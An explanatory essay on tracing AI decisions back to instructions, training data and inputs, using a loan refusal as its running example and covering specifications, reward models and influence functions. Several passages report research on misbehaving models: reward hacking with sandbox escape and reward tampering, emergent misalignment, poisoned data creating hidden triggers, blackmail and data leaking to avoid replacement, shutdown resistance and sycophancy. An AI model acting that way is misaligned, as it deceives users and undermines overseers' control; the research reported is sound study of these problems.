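# Tracing AI decisions back to instructions, data and inputs

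## What it means to trace an AI decision

Tracing an AI decision means identifying, with evidence, what made a difference to it. This may be an instruction someone wrote, the data that shaped the system, the input it received, or a step in its internal computation. Tracing matters most when AI systems help make decisions about people. Legge (2026), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, gives the examples of loan applications, hospital beds and job interviews. Legge describes what is usually called the "black box problem", in which people can see what goes into an AI model and what comes out, but what happens in between can be a mystery. The term is slightly misleading because a developer can inspect every number in between and still be unable to tell an applicant why the system reached its decision.

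### One refusal, two systems

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant whose debts are 45% of income. If the lender uses a conventional program, an engineer can find the line of code responsible, such as "refuse if debts exceed 40% of income", and check the version history to see who wrote it and when. The engineer can also work out the counterfactual, which is what the output would have been if one thing had been different. If the applicant's debts had been 39% of income, this rule would not have refused the loan. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the general point that ordinary software does something because a person specifically programmed it to.

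Even here, knowing the author and date does not explain why the lender chose 40% rather than 45%. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from engineering disasters, points out that programmers' tools keep version histories automatically, while teams record their changing goals and requirements in ad hoc documents at best. Engineers carefully trace requirements through to the code only in heavily regulated fields, such as medical devices and flight control.

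Now suppose the lender replaces the program with a language model, a system that produces text in response to text, gives it the application file and asks it to approve or refuse. It refuses the same applicant. The model contains no line about 40%. An engineer who opens it finds what Amodei calls "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), contrasted a variable in ordinary code, which has a readable name such as "last_character_typed", with a number inside a neural network, which has only a position, such as node *i* in layer *j*. The lender could write the 40% rule into its request, but the model would follow the rule only as far as its training had disposed it to follow such instructions.

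### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes a transformed version of the sum to the next layer. The weights are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, in a very large body of text. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and an algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇L(*w*), where L is the loss, ∇L points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Anthropic's *Training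 Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, including software code, mathematical data, prose in many languages and synthetic text.

A model at this stage continues text but makes a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or a scoring program rate them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a high rating, or reward, more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this later training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. "Constitution" is Anthropic's name for a model specification, a document in which a developer writes down how its model should behave.

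Nobody has to have stated a lending rule at any of these stages. The pretraining data may have included banking manuals and forum complaints about defaults, and later training may have rewarded cautious answers about money. All of this can contribute to the refusal.

To use the finished model, the lender's software sends it a prompt. The prompt usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model's operator places before the user's message, followed by the application file. The model converts the text into numbers and processes them through its layers. The intermediate numbers are called activations and, unlike the weights, are specific to this input. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in words, before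 the answer. The transcript is the stored record of what the model received, wrote and did in one session.

A system's behaviour therefore depends on more than its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so the cause of a blocked request may lie outside the weights. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests. According to *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), behaviour depends on the source code, model version, instructions, tools, document retrieval set-up, runtime settings and environment. Most of these can change while the code stays the same. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and AI systems and found none that by default records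 an identifier computed from the contents of the whole combination. On 16 of the 27 platforms that serve models or agents, the default is a version number, which can stop matching what it labels. A lender that recorded only its model's name could not reconstruct a decision to refuse a loan last March.

### Four questions inside one "why"

An applicant who asks why the model refused may be asking any of four questions, each of which needs different evidence: which part of the file affected the refusal, which training material affected it, which internal steps produced it, or which person or organisation is responsible for it.

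An analyst starts with the applicant's file, deletes a sentence about eight months without work, runs the model again and gets an approval. This is a simple form of feature attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. The analyst now knows that the employment gap affected the decision on this applicant, but not where the model's tendency to penalize gaps came from.

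Training-data attribution addresses that gap by estimating how much particular training examples contributed to an output. For example, several thousand pages may have linked interrupted employment to default, and a model trained without them would have approved the loan. The same pages will have had some influence on many other answers, including approvals, so the finding does not identify which sentence decided this case. It also does not make the people who wrote the pages responsible for a decision they did not know about.

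A researcher who can inspect a model's weights and activations (white-box access), rather than only its outputs (black-box access), could look for the mechanism behind a decision. Suppose one pattern of activations appears whenever a file suggests unstable income, and suppressing the pattern turns the refusal into an approval. The researcher would then have good evidence about an internal step, but still wouldn't know which documents gave rise to the pattern or whether a lender ought to refuse people on that ground.

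Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that we can establish who is answerable without waiting for the technical answers. A lender that deploys a system has already judged it fit for purpose, and outsiders can demand the grounds for that judgement. Kroll considers it a category error to call the system inscrutable, because doing so shifts responsibility from the people who designed, built and deployed the tool to the tool itself. One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Clothing may well correlate with income, but it does not make a borrower creditworthy. A lender that tested the model critically would reject it, and deploying inadequate technology anyway is malpractice.

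Kroll's argument is persuasive about responsibility, since a regulator can ask a lender what testing it did without a map of the model's activations. Kroll also doubts the value of explaining individual decisions, arguing that such explanations miss aggregate effects such as discrimination and give the person little understanding. That part is harder to accept, because a lender can reject the clothing model only after finding out that clothing matters, and finding that out is feature attribution. General-purpose language models add a further difficulty. The developer did not build the model for lending, and the lender that chose this use did not train it, so each holds part of the evidence about whether the model was fit for that use.

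### Explanation, traceability and audit

The vocabulary is unsettled, and many researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. It helps to reserve "interpretability" for how well a person can understand a model's inner workings. An explanation is a statement to someone about why the model produced a particular output, and it can be false. A post-hoc explanation is one computed after the fact for a model that wasn't built to provide one.

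The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which Azarang quotes, defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tasks. Kroll's later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), is more demanding. It requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. For AI agents, which act through tools such as email and files, the emphasis is on the sequence of events. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of one such agent, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how an output or action came about, including the inputs, intermediate decisions, use of memory and tool calls.

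Reconstructing the sequence of steps does not establish what caused the decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) distinguishes between records that let an auditor put the steps in order and records that also let the auditor re-run one step with a changed action while keeping the randomness in the rest of the run the same. Only the second kind makes it possible to determine which component caused the decision. A lender might be able to show that its system fetched a credit report, summarised it and then refused the application, but not that the summary made any difference.

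A system is auditable if someone can check claims about it against evidence. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls for audits to confirm that a system meets its stated requirements, including fairness, both in tests and on real workloads. It also calls for systems to support forensic analysis when a criminal investigation needs it, and warns that an interface for auditors may help an adversary work out how the algorithm operates and attack it. Azarang adds the notion of justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time gave good enough grounds for putting the system into use. An auditable system can lack this, as when a lender has perfect logs from a model it never had good grounds to deploy.

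### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the applicant asks for the reason and the model replies that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. The reply sounds right but may have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to distrust it.

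Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human opinion as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out usefulness, using the example of a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The tool would help people make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would never reflect how the model reached its answers.

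A proper check must be able to produce evidence against the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of tools that translate a model's internal states into text, sets this condition and cites a finding from 2018. Some explanation methods gave the same output even after researchers randomised the model's weights, so that output could not have been about the model. In the loan case, the analyst could lower the debts in the file to 20% of income and run the model again. A second refusal would count against the stated reason, though not conclusively, because if the debts and the employment gap were each enough for a refusal, removing either one alone would not change the decision.

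Such difficulties are one reason measurement remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on substitute tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed that researchers stop judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Because an explanation simplifies, it will be wrong somewhere, so the practical aim is to establish whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

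### Why access to every weight is not an explanation

An engineer with the weights, the prompt and the runtime settings, including any random choices, could in principle repeat the calculation behind the refusal and get the same result. That would verify the output, but it would give the applicant nothing to contest, because the individual numbers do not stand for debts or jobs in the way that the parts of the 40% rule do. Someone would still have to find which patterns among the numbers correspond to anything a person would recognise, and then show by experiment that those patterns affected the result.

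Watching the weights form does not remove the problem either. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which is ignorance of what patterns a trained network encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how training produced them. Designers often do not understand the learning process even though they have full access to it. Stein and Raidl attribute this to properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature. Training is sensitive to the starting values of the weights, much as a slight nudge can decide which side of a roof a ball on the ridge rolls down. It involves feedback, since each adjustment depends on the weights left by earlier ones. It is also sensitive to the training data, which serve as the network's environment. Even with a log of every adjustment, an engineer would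 therefore struggle to establish that a particular document had led the model to penalize employment gaps.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how such systems learn. Their argument is conceptual and concerns supervised learning in feed-forward networks, a simpler setting than the multi-stage training of a language model. Even if they are right, a researcher who cannot follow billions of weights through training can still change one thing, such as a set of documents, a sentence in the file or a pattern of activations, and measure the effect on the refusal.

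## How written rules become trained behaviour

The developer of the lender's model may well have written a rule against penalising people for gaps in employment, and the model may still have refused the applicant over the eight months without work. Unlike a rule in a system prompt, which the model receives every time someone uses it, a rule in a model specification reaches the model only through training material that people and other models produce from it.

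*Model Behavior / Model Specs*, a short guide to this work, calls turning written rules into trained behaviour the conversion problem. The algorithm that adjusts the weights cannot use a rule written in English directly, so the developer has to supply examples to imitate, a score to raise, or a preference between two answers. The guide's example is the rule that a model should keep working on long tasks instead of stopping early. Staff turn this rule into scenarios, a judge that grades what the model does in them, and an evaluation that tracks whether the behaviour is improving.

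### From a sentence to a change in the weights

Some of a rule's meaning is unsettled before training begins. If the specification contains both the rule about employment gaps and a rule to follow the operator's lending criteria, it may not be clear which takes priority. In 2025 Anthropic generated more than 300,000 queries that forced models from four developers to trade one value against another. The queries exposed thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications, and each model had its own pattern of priorities. Whoever prepares the training material has to settle such cases, and the model learns from their reading of the rule.

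One way written rules reach the model is through raters, people who compare two answers and pick the better one. Under their guidelines, they might have to mark down an answer that treats an employment gap as a sign of unreliability. The developer then trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict the raters' choices. In the usual formulation, it gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The developer then uses these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not the reason. If the answers that ignored employment gaps also tended to be shorter and friendlier, the preference model may learn to reward brevity and warmth.

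A developer can instead write a grading rubric and have a judge model apply it. This keeps the text closer to the training signal, because the judge reads the criterion every time it grades an answer. But the training algorithm receives only the judge's numerical score. A rubric that gives a point for not mentioning the employment gap would also give that point to a model that refused because of the gap but didn't mention it.

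Example answers contain much more detail than a score. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic produced one set. Researchers split Claude's constitution into sections and generated scenarios in which a user asks for help with a difficult problem. Claude revised each prompt and wrote a response under a system prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution. It then rewrote the response with the relevant section in view. For another set, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules while it wrote the answers, then deleted those instructions before training. The model in training therefore imitates answers shaped by instructions it never sees. It may also pick up other habits of the model that wrote the answers.

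Training turns written rules into adjustments to the model's weights. In the simplest case, after *T* training steps the weights are *w*₀ − η(∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇L_T), where *w*₀ is the starting point, η is the learning rate, and each ∇L term comes from one batch of examples or rewards. The final weights contain only the total, not a record of the individual terms. A developer can keep a separate log that links every example to the section of the constitution it came from. Influence functions and related methods can then be used to estimate how much any of that text affected an answer.

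### When the reward and the rule come apart

Training can raise a model's reward without producing the behaviour that the reward is meant to measure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced the habit to training environments (tasks with a scoring procedure) whose prompts did mention one. The model was also piling on disclaimers and caveats, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to weights saved before the habits appeared, and changed the environments.

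This behaviour was easier to trace than most, because the model was repeating a distinctive word from particular prompts. The attribution rests mainly on that match. In a later comparison relevant to the wider problem, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that either had rewarded cheating in at least one training run or had turned out to be open to it. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. The same model misbehaved less before this training, which is good evidence that the environments were responsible, but the comparison does not show which of the 80 mattered most. Such flaws are not rare. When Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included exploitable rewards, broken tasks and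 misconfiguration.

Developers also combine several rewards, and changing one can weaken another. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing poor ideas. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. In an account published the following month, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI presented this combination of changes as the likely cause and did not say how much each contributed.

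To quantify such shares, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

### Lessons that spread beyond the training data

Even when the training signal is exactly what the developer intended, the model may learn more from it than expected. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions they had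 fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for the same kind of insecure code for a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the original result. The result seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the original version was quietly harming the person it was supposed to help. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists explanations ranging from ordinary learning from data to the idea that fine-tuning selects among characters the model already knows from pretraining.

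Training data can change a model's views on unrelated subjects without containing anything harmful or false. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers, all of them factually defensible. The model's views shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Data sets on workplace policy and practical finance had similar effects. A lender that fine-tuned a model on its own advice to customers could plausibly change how the model handled subjects the lender had never considered.

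Cloud and colleagues demonstrated subliminal learning in a 2025 study published by Anthropic. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the data never mentioned owls. Misalignment can also pass between models this way, through data that looks harmless. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, meaning the same weights before fine-tuning. This suggests that the numbers carry small statistical traces of the teacher's weights, which move a matching student's weights in the same direction. An analyst reading the data would find nothing objectionable and could not point to any part of it as the source of the preference.

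Something similar may happen outside such contrived set-ups. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini acquired from example answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in an artificial test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, while dropping those prompts from the training data did not. This suggests that the model that wrote the answers was a source of the behaviour, though Engels and Nanda could not identify which examples, or which features of them, transmitted it.

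### Predicting what a data set will teach

Side effects of training are hard to predict, so developers have often discovered them only afterwards. Ye and colleagues note that a set of business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased dishonesty, and that this link emerged only after the model was in use.

Researchers had only dozens of known examples to study, so Ye and colleagues, at the nonprofit Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built a system to produce them in bulk. They chose eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering as if in the nineteenth century. Their software searched for small data sets, of about 150 questions and answers each, that looked like ordinary training material but would induce one of these behaviours. It tested each candidate by fine-tuning a small model on it. When a stronger model re-graded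 the results, 6,575 of the 9,119 candidates still raised the target behaviour above its normal rate. One set consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

Ye and colleagues also tested the data sets on five models other than the small one. About 72% of the sets induced the same behaviour in all five. The share was 53% for the sets whose effects were hardest to predict.

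To test whether experts could have predicted the effects, the researchers showed 64 of the data sets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many data sets induced several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 scored 86%, but this overstates how well it identified the intended behaviours. When it did not name the behaviour a data set was designed to produce, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which was true of 67% of the data sets. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, GPT-5.6 scored 57% and the participants 21%, against 12.5% for guessing.

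The data sets are also small and artificial, their effects are often modest, and some did not reproduce when Ye and colleagues trained on them again. Still, another test in November 2026, described in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026), also found prediction to be possible but weak. A research group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 traits, measured how every other trait changed, and invited outsiders to predict the results. The score was a rank correlation, which is 0 when the predicted order has no relation to the real one. The best entry scored 0.30 or 0.36 out of a possible 0.85, depending on how the organisers treated blank predictions.

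Tracing behaviour back to training data is difficult partly because an example's effect depends on the other examples in the data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating, each with a system prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before training. They then mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt until the cheating examples made up 20% of the data. Misaligned answers rose to 16% with the grading-script prompt and did not change without it.

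Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every example contains both the task and the special prompt, training tends to link the cheating to the task. Clean examples of the same task prevent this, and training links the cheating to the prompt instead, making the prompt a hidden trigger. An auditor who checked either part of the data separately could miss the problem.

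*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes to address such problems by training a model on a large body of experiments on another model, so that it can answer questions about that model's behaviour.

### Tightening the link

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads synthetic documents that discuss its specification. This stage is meant to teach the model the reasons behind the example answers used in fine-tuning, which the answers themselves leave unclear, so that it generalises from them as intended.

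In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by attachment to American culture. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about one specification, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Because the fine-tuning data was the same, the difference must come from the documents. This is some of the most direct evidence that a written specification can cause a trained behaviour.

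Li and colleagues then tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model acting for a company learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential data. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on example answers that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough data, both methods brought the second model's rate close to zero, so the advantage of midtraining may not last at larger scale.

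The content of the specification also affected how models behaved. Some models trained on bare rules reinterpreted those rules to justify harmful actions. One Qwen model did this in 20% of cases when trained on bare rules, 12% when the specification added more detailed sub-rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind each rule.

Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Claude models. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave, in scenarios much like the test, reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included ethical reasoning about the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma worked just as well with far less data. The last step in producing that advice was for Claude to rewrite its answer with the constitution in view. When the researchers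 left out this step, the misalignment rate rose to 19%. This comparison measures the effect of one stage in turning written rules into behaviour, but it does not separate the influence of the constitution's text from the benefit of a second draft.

Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

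OpenAI's results are less encouraging. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents depicted aligned or misaligned AI. These results suggest that the benefit depends on the documents and on the training that follows. They do not contradict the result of Li and colleagues, because OpenAI was not teaching a specification with reasons attached.

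Developers can also inspect the data before using it. The interpretability company Goodfire built a tool that predicts what a model will learn from preference data (pairs of better and worse answers). Training on two public collections of these pairs, Dolci and Tulu 3, improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced the problem to individual examples, many of which used a fictional setting to make an unsafe reply seem legitimate, and found that training on a corrected version of the data improved both safety and performance. Goodfire could do this because the research institute Ai2 publishes its models' training data, whereas a lender using a closed model has no access to the training data behind it.

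In ordinary fine-tuning, removing the examples suspected of causing a habit often fails to remove the habit. Rosser and Lee tried to eliminate habits such as heavy use of bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They filtered out the examples that showed each habit and retrained the model, but most of the habits changed little.

Even if developers get a model to follow its specification more closely, that does not identify the source of a particular answer. If the lender's model disregarded employment gaps in 95% of tests, any one of those decisions could be partly due to the rule, to pages about employment law in the pretraining data, or to examples written for a different rule. The two cheese models, for example, had learned the same preferences about cheese, so an answer on that subject would not show which specification the model had been trained on. Li and colleagues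 could tell the specifications apart only because they had trained a separate model on each and asked both about other things.

A developer could test the employment-gap rule in the same way, by training one model with it and one without. That would be expensive for a large model, and it would measure how much the rule changes the refusal rate across many applications. The developer would still have to work out whether the rule, or the lack of it, had made the difference for the one applicant who was refused.

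## Tracing an output to training data

Training one model with the employment-gap rule and one without it would measure the rule's effect. The same kind of comparison defines the goal of training-data attribution. To find out whether a web page linking career breaks to default contributed to the refusal, the developer would delete the page, retrain the model and give it the same application file. Any change in the probability of a refusal is the page's effect. Nobody can retrain the model for each of several billion pages, so researchers try to estimate that change.

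### Estimating the effect of one example

The classic way to estimate the effect of removing a training example is the influence function, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017. It gives each example an importance, a number that multiplies the example's loss during training. The importance is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example. The technique calculates, without retraining, how the model would respond to a tiny reduction below 1. It then estimates the effect of removal by assuming that the response continues at the same rate down to 0.

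Write θ for the weights of the trained model and L(z, θ) for its loss on example z. At the end of training, in the ideal case, the gradients of the loss on all the examples add up to zero, because otherwise a further small step could reduce the total. If the importance of z falls slightly, the sum is no longer zero, and θ has to move until it is. Working out this movement for a full removal gives

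change in θ ≈ H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Once z no longer holds them back, the weights tend to drift along the gradient ∇L(z, θ), towards a higher loss on z. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the total loss curves upwards as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the gradient into a distance. Where the loss curves sharply, the training data hold the weights firmly in place, so they move only a little. To get the effect on an output f, such as the log-probability of the refusal, one multiplies by the gradient of f:

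change in f ≈ ∇f(θ) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

A model with a single weight shows how this works and how it can be inaccurate. Fitting y = θx by least squares to the points (1,2), (2,4) and (3,9) gives a θ equal to the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 37/14, or about 2.64. The first two points lie on a line with a slope of 2, and the third pulls the slope up. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the third point is x(θx − y) = 3 × (7.93 − 9) ≈ −3.21, and H is the sum of the squares, 14. The estimated drop in θ from removing the third point is therefore 3.21/14, or about 0.23. Refitting the line to the other two points gives a θ of exactly 2, so the actual drop is about 0.64.

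The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss with the third point still in the data. That point contributes 9 of the total curvature of 14. Without it the curvature is 5, and 3.21/5 gives the correct 0.64. If the third point has importance *a*, the best fit is θ = (10 + 27*a*)/(5 + 9*a*). The slope of this curve is 0.23 at *a* = 1 and 1.8 at *a* = 0, but the influence function uses only the slope at *a* = 1.

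In a large training set, a single document rarely supplies so much of the curvature, but copies cause a different problem. If we replace the third point with two copies of (30,90), the best θ becomes 2.997. The new point also lies on a line with a slope of 3, but it affects the fit much more because it is further from the origin. Removing one copy barely changes θ because the other still keeps it close to 3.

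| Points in the data | Points removed | Estimated fall in θ | Fall after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), (2,4), (3,9) | (3,9) | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| (1,2), (2,4), (30,90) twice | one copy of (30,90) | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| (1,2), (2,4), (30,90) twice | both copies of (30,90) | 0.003 | 0.997 |

Even a perfect method would estimate a negligible effect for the single copy, because retraining without it would change almost nothing. The problem in the last row is worse, because the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. If hundreds of websites had copied the page about career breaks, an analyst who scored the copies one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

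### Scaling up to language models

For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it too large to store or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) still produced estimates for a model of that size by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from much smaller tables. The method also needs a gradient for every training sequence it considers, so they calculated each gradient once for dozens of outputs and used a keyword filter to reduce the number of sequences.

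In one output studied, an assistant asked to consent to being shut down replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training sequences shared only words with the output, such as "continue" and "existing"; one was about the election of an American bishop. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential sequences were related to the output in theme. The top one was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models seemed to generalise from more abstract similarities, although a sequence lost almost all of its influence if its key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

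Grosse and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this work. Other researchers had already found that influence functions for neural networks match actual retraining poorly. At best, they approximate a more local quantity, which concerns small shifts around the model's existing weights. The calculation also covered only some of the layers and a fraction of the pretraining text, and it left out fine-tuning, although the reply about shutdown came from a fine-tuned assistant. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) has since extended the approach to models that go through both pretraining and fine-tuning. In its test on a tiny language model, leaving out the attention layers, as Grosse and colleagues had done, reduced the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52.

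*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) replaced the approximate Hessian with a calculation over the actual training run. The method works back from the final output to the first step, adding up how much each example's importance affected the output through every step. This gives the exact slope at an importance of 1. The method uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), where the algorithm had worked on models with up to 2 billion weights.

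To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual loss on a test example with the loss MAGIC predicted. They repeated this for many random subsets and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and no better than chance on Gemma.

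This is a large advance, but the test removes a small random sample, in which no single example is likely to dominate. Accuracy fell as the sample grew towards 20% of the data. MAGIC computes the slope exactly but still extrapolates from it in a straight line, so it would also give 0.23 for the three points above.

It also needs a separate pass through the training run for each output, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of passes in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One pass can measure a weighted mixture of many outputs, so they estimated the individual scores from a small number of mixtures. For 500 outputs of a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, 500 separate passes gave a correlation of 0.995. The better of their two methods gave a correlation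 of 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50. An auditor examining thousands of loan decisions would still have to choose between paying for a very large amount of compute and accepting rough estimates.

### Testing attribution on practical tasks

Checking an attribution method by retraining takes hundreds of training runs, which is not feasible for large models. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead tested methods on three possible uses: choosing training data, finding harmful examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler techniques often did as well. In choosing pretraining data, for instance, comparing gradients took about eleven times as much computation as a keyword search but produced a model of almost the same quality.

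In the test on harmful data, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best gradient-based method scored 0.70 on one small model. Its score fell to 0.52 when the harmless data included refusals of harmful requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples. A classifier that just read the examples scored 0.83 without the refusals and 0.82 with them. The comparison may be slightly unfair to attribution, because a refusal can influence how a model handles harmful requests without being harmful itself. Still, the result means that a developer searching for the source of unfair loan refusals could delete the examples that taught the model to be fair.

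Attribution traced facts better than keyword search did when Jiao and colleagues made word matching less useful. In earlier tests, the document containing a fact usually shared words with the model's answer, so a keyword search could find it. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that matching words no longer identified the source. On a model with 8 billion weights, comparing gradients placed 63% of the relevant documents in the top 50, against 31% for a keyword search. Comparing the model's activations also found 63% and took less computation.

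### Matching text and supporting documents

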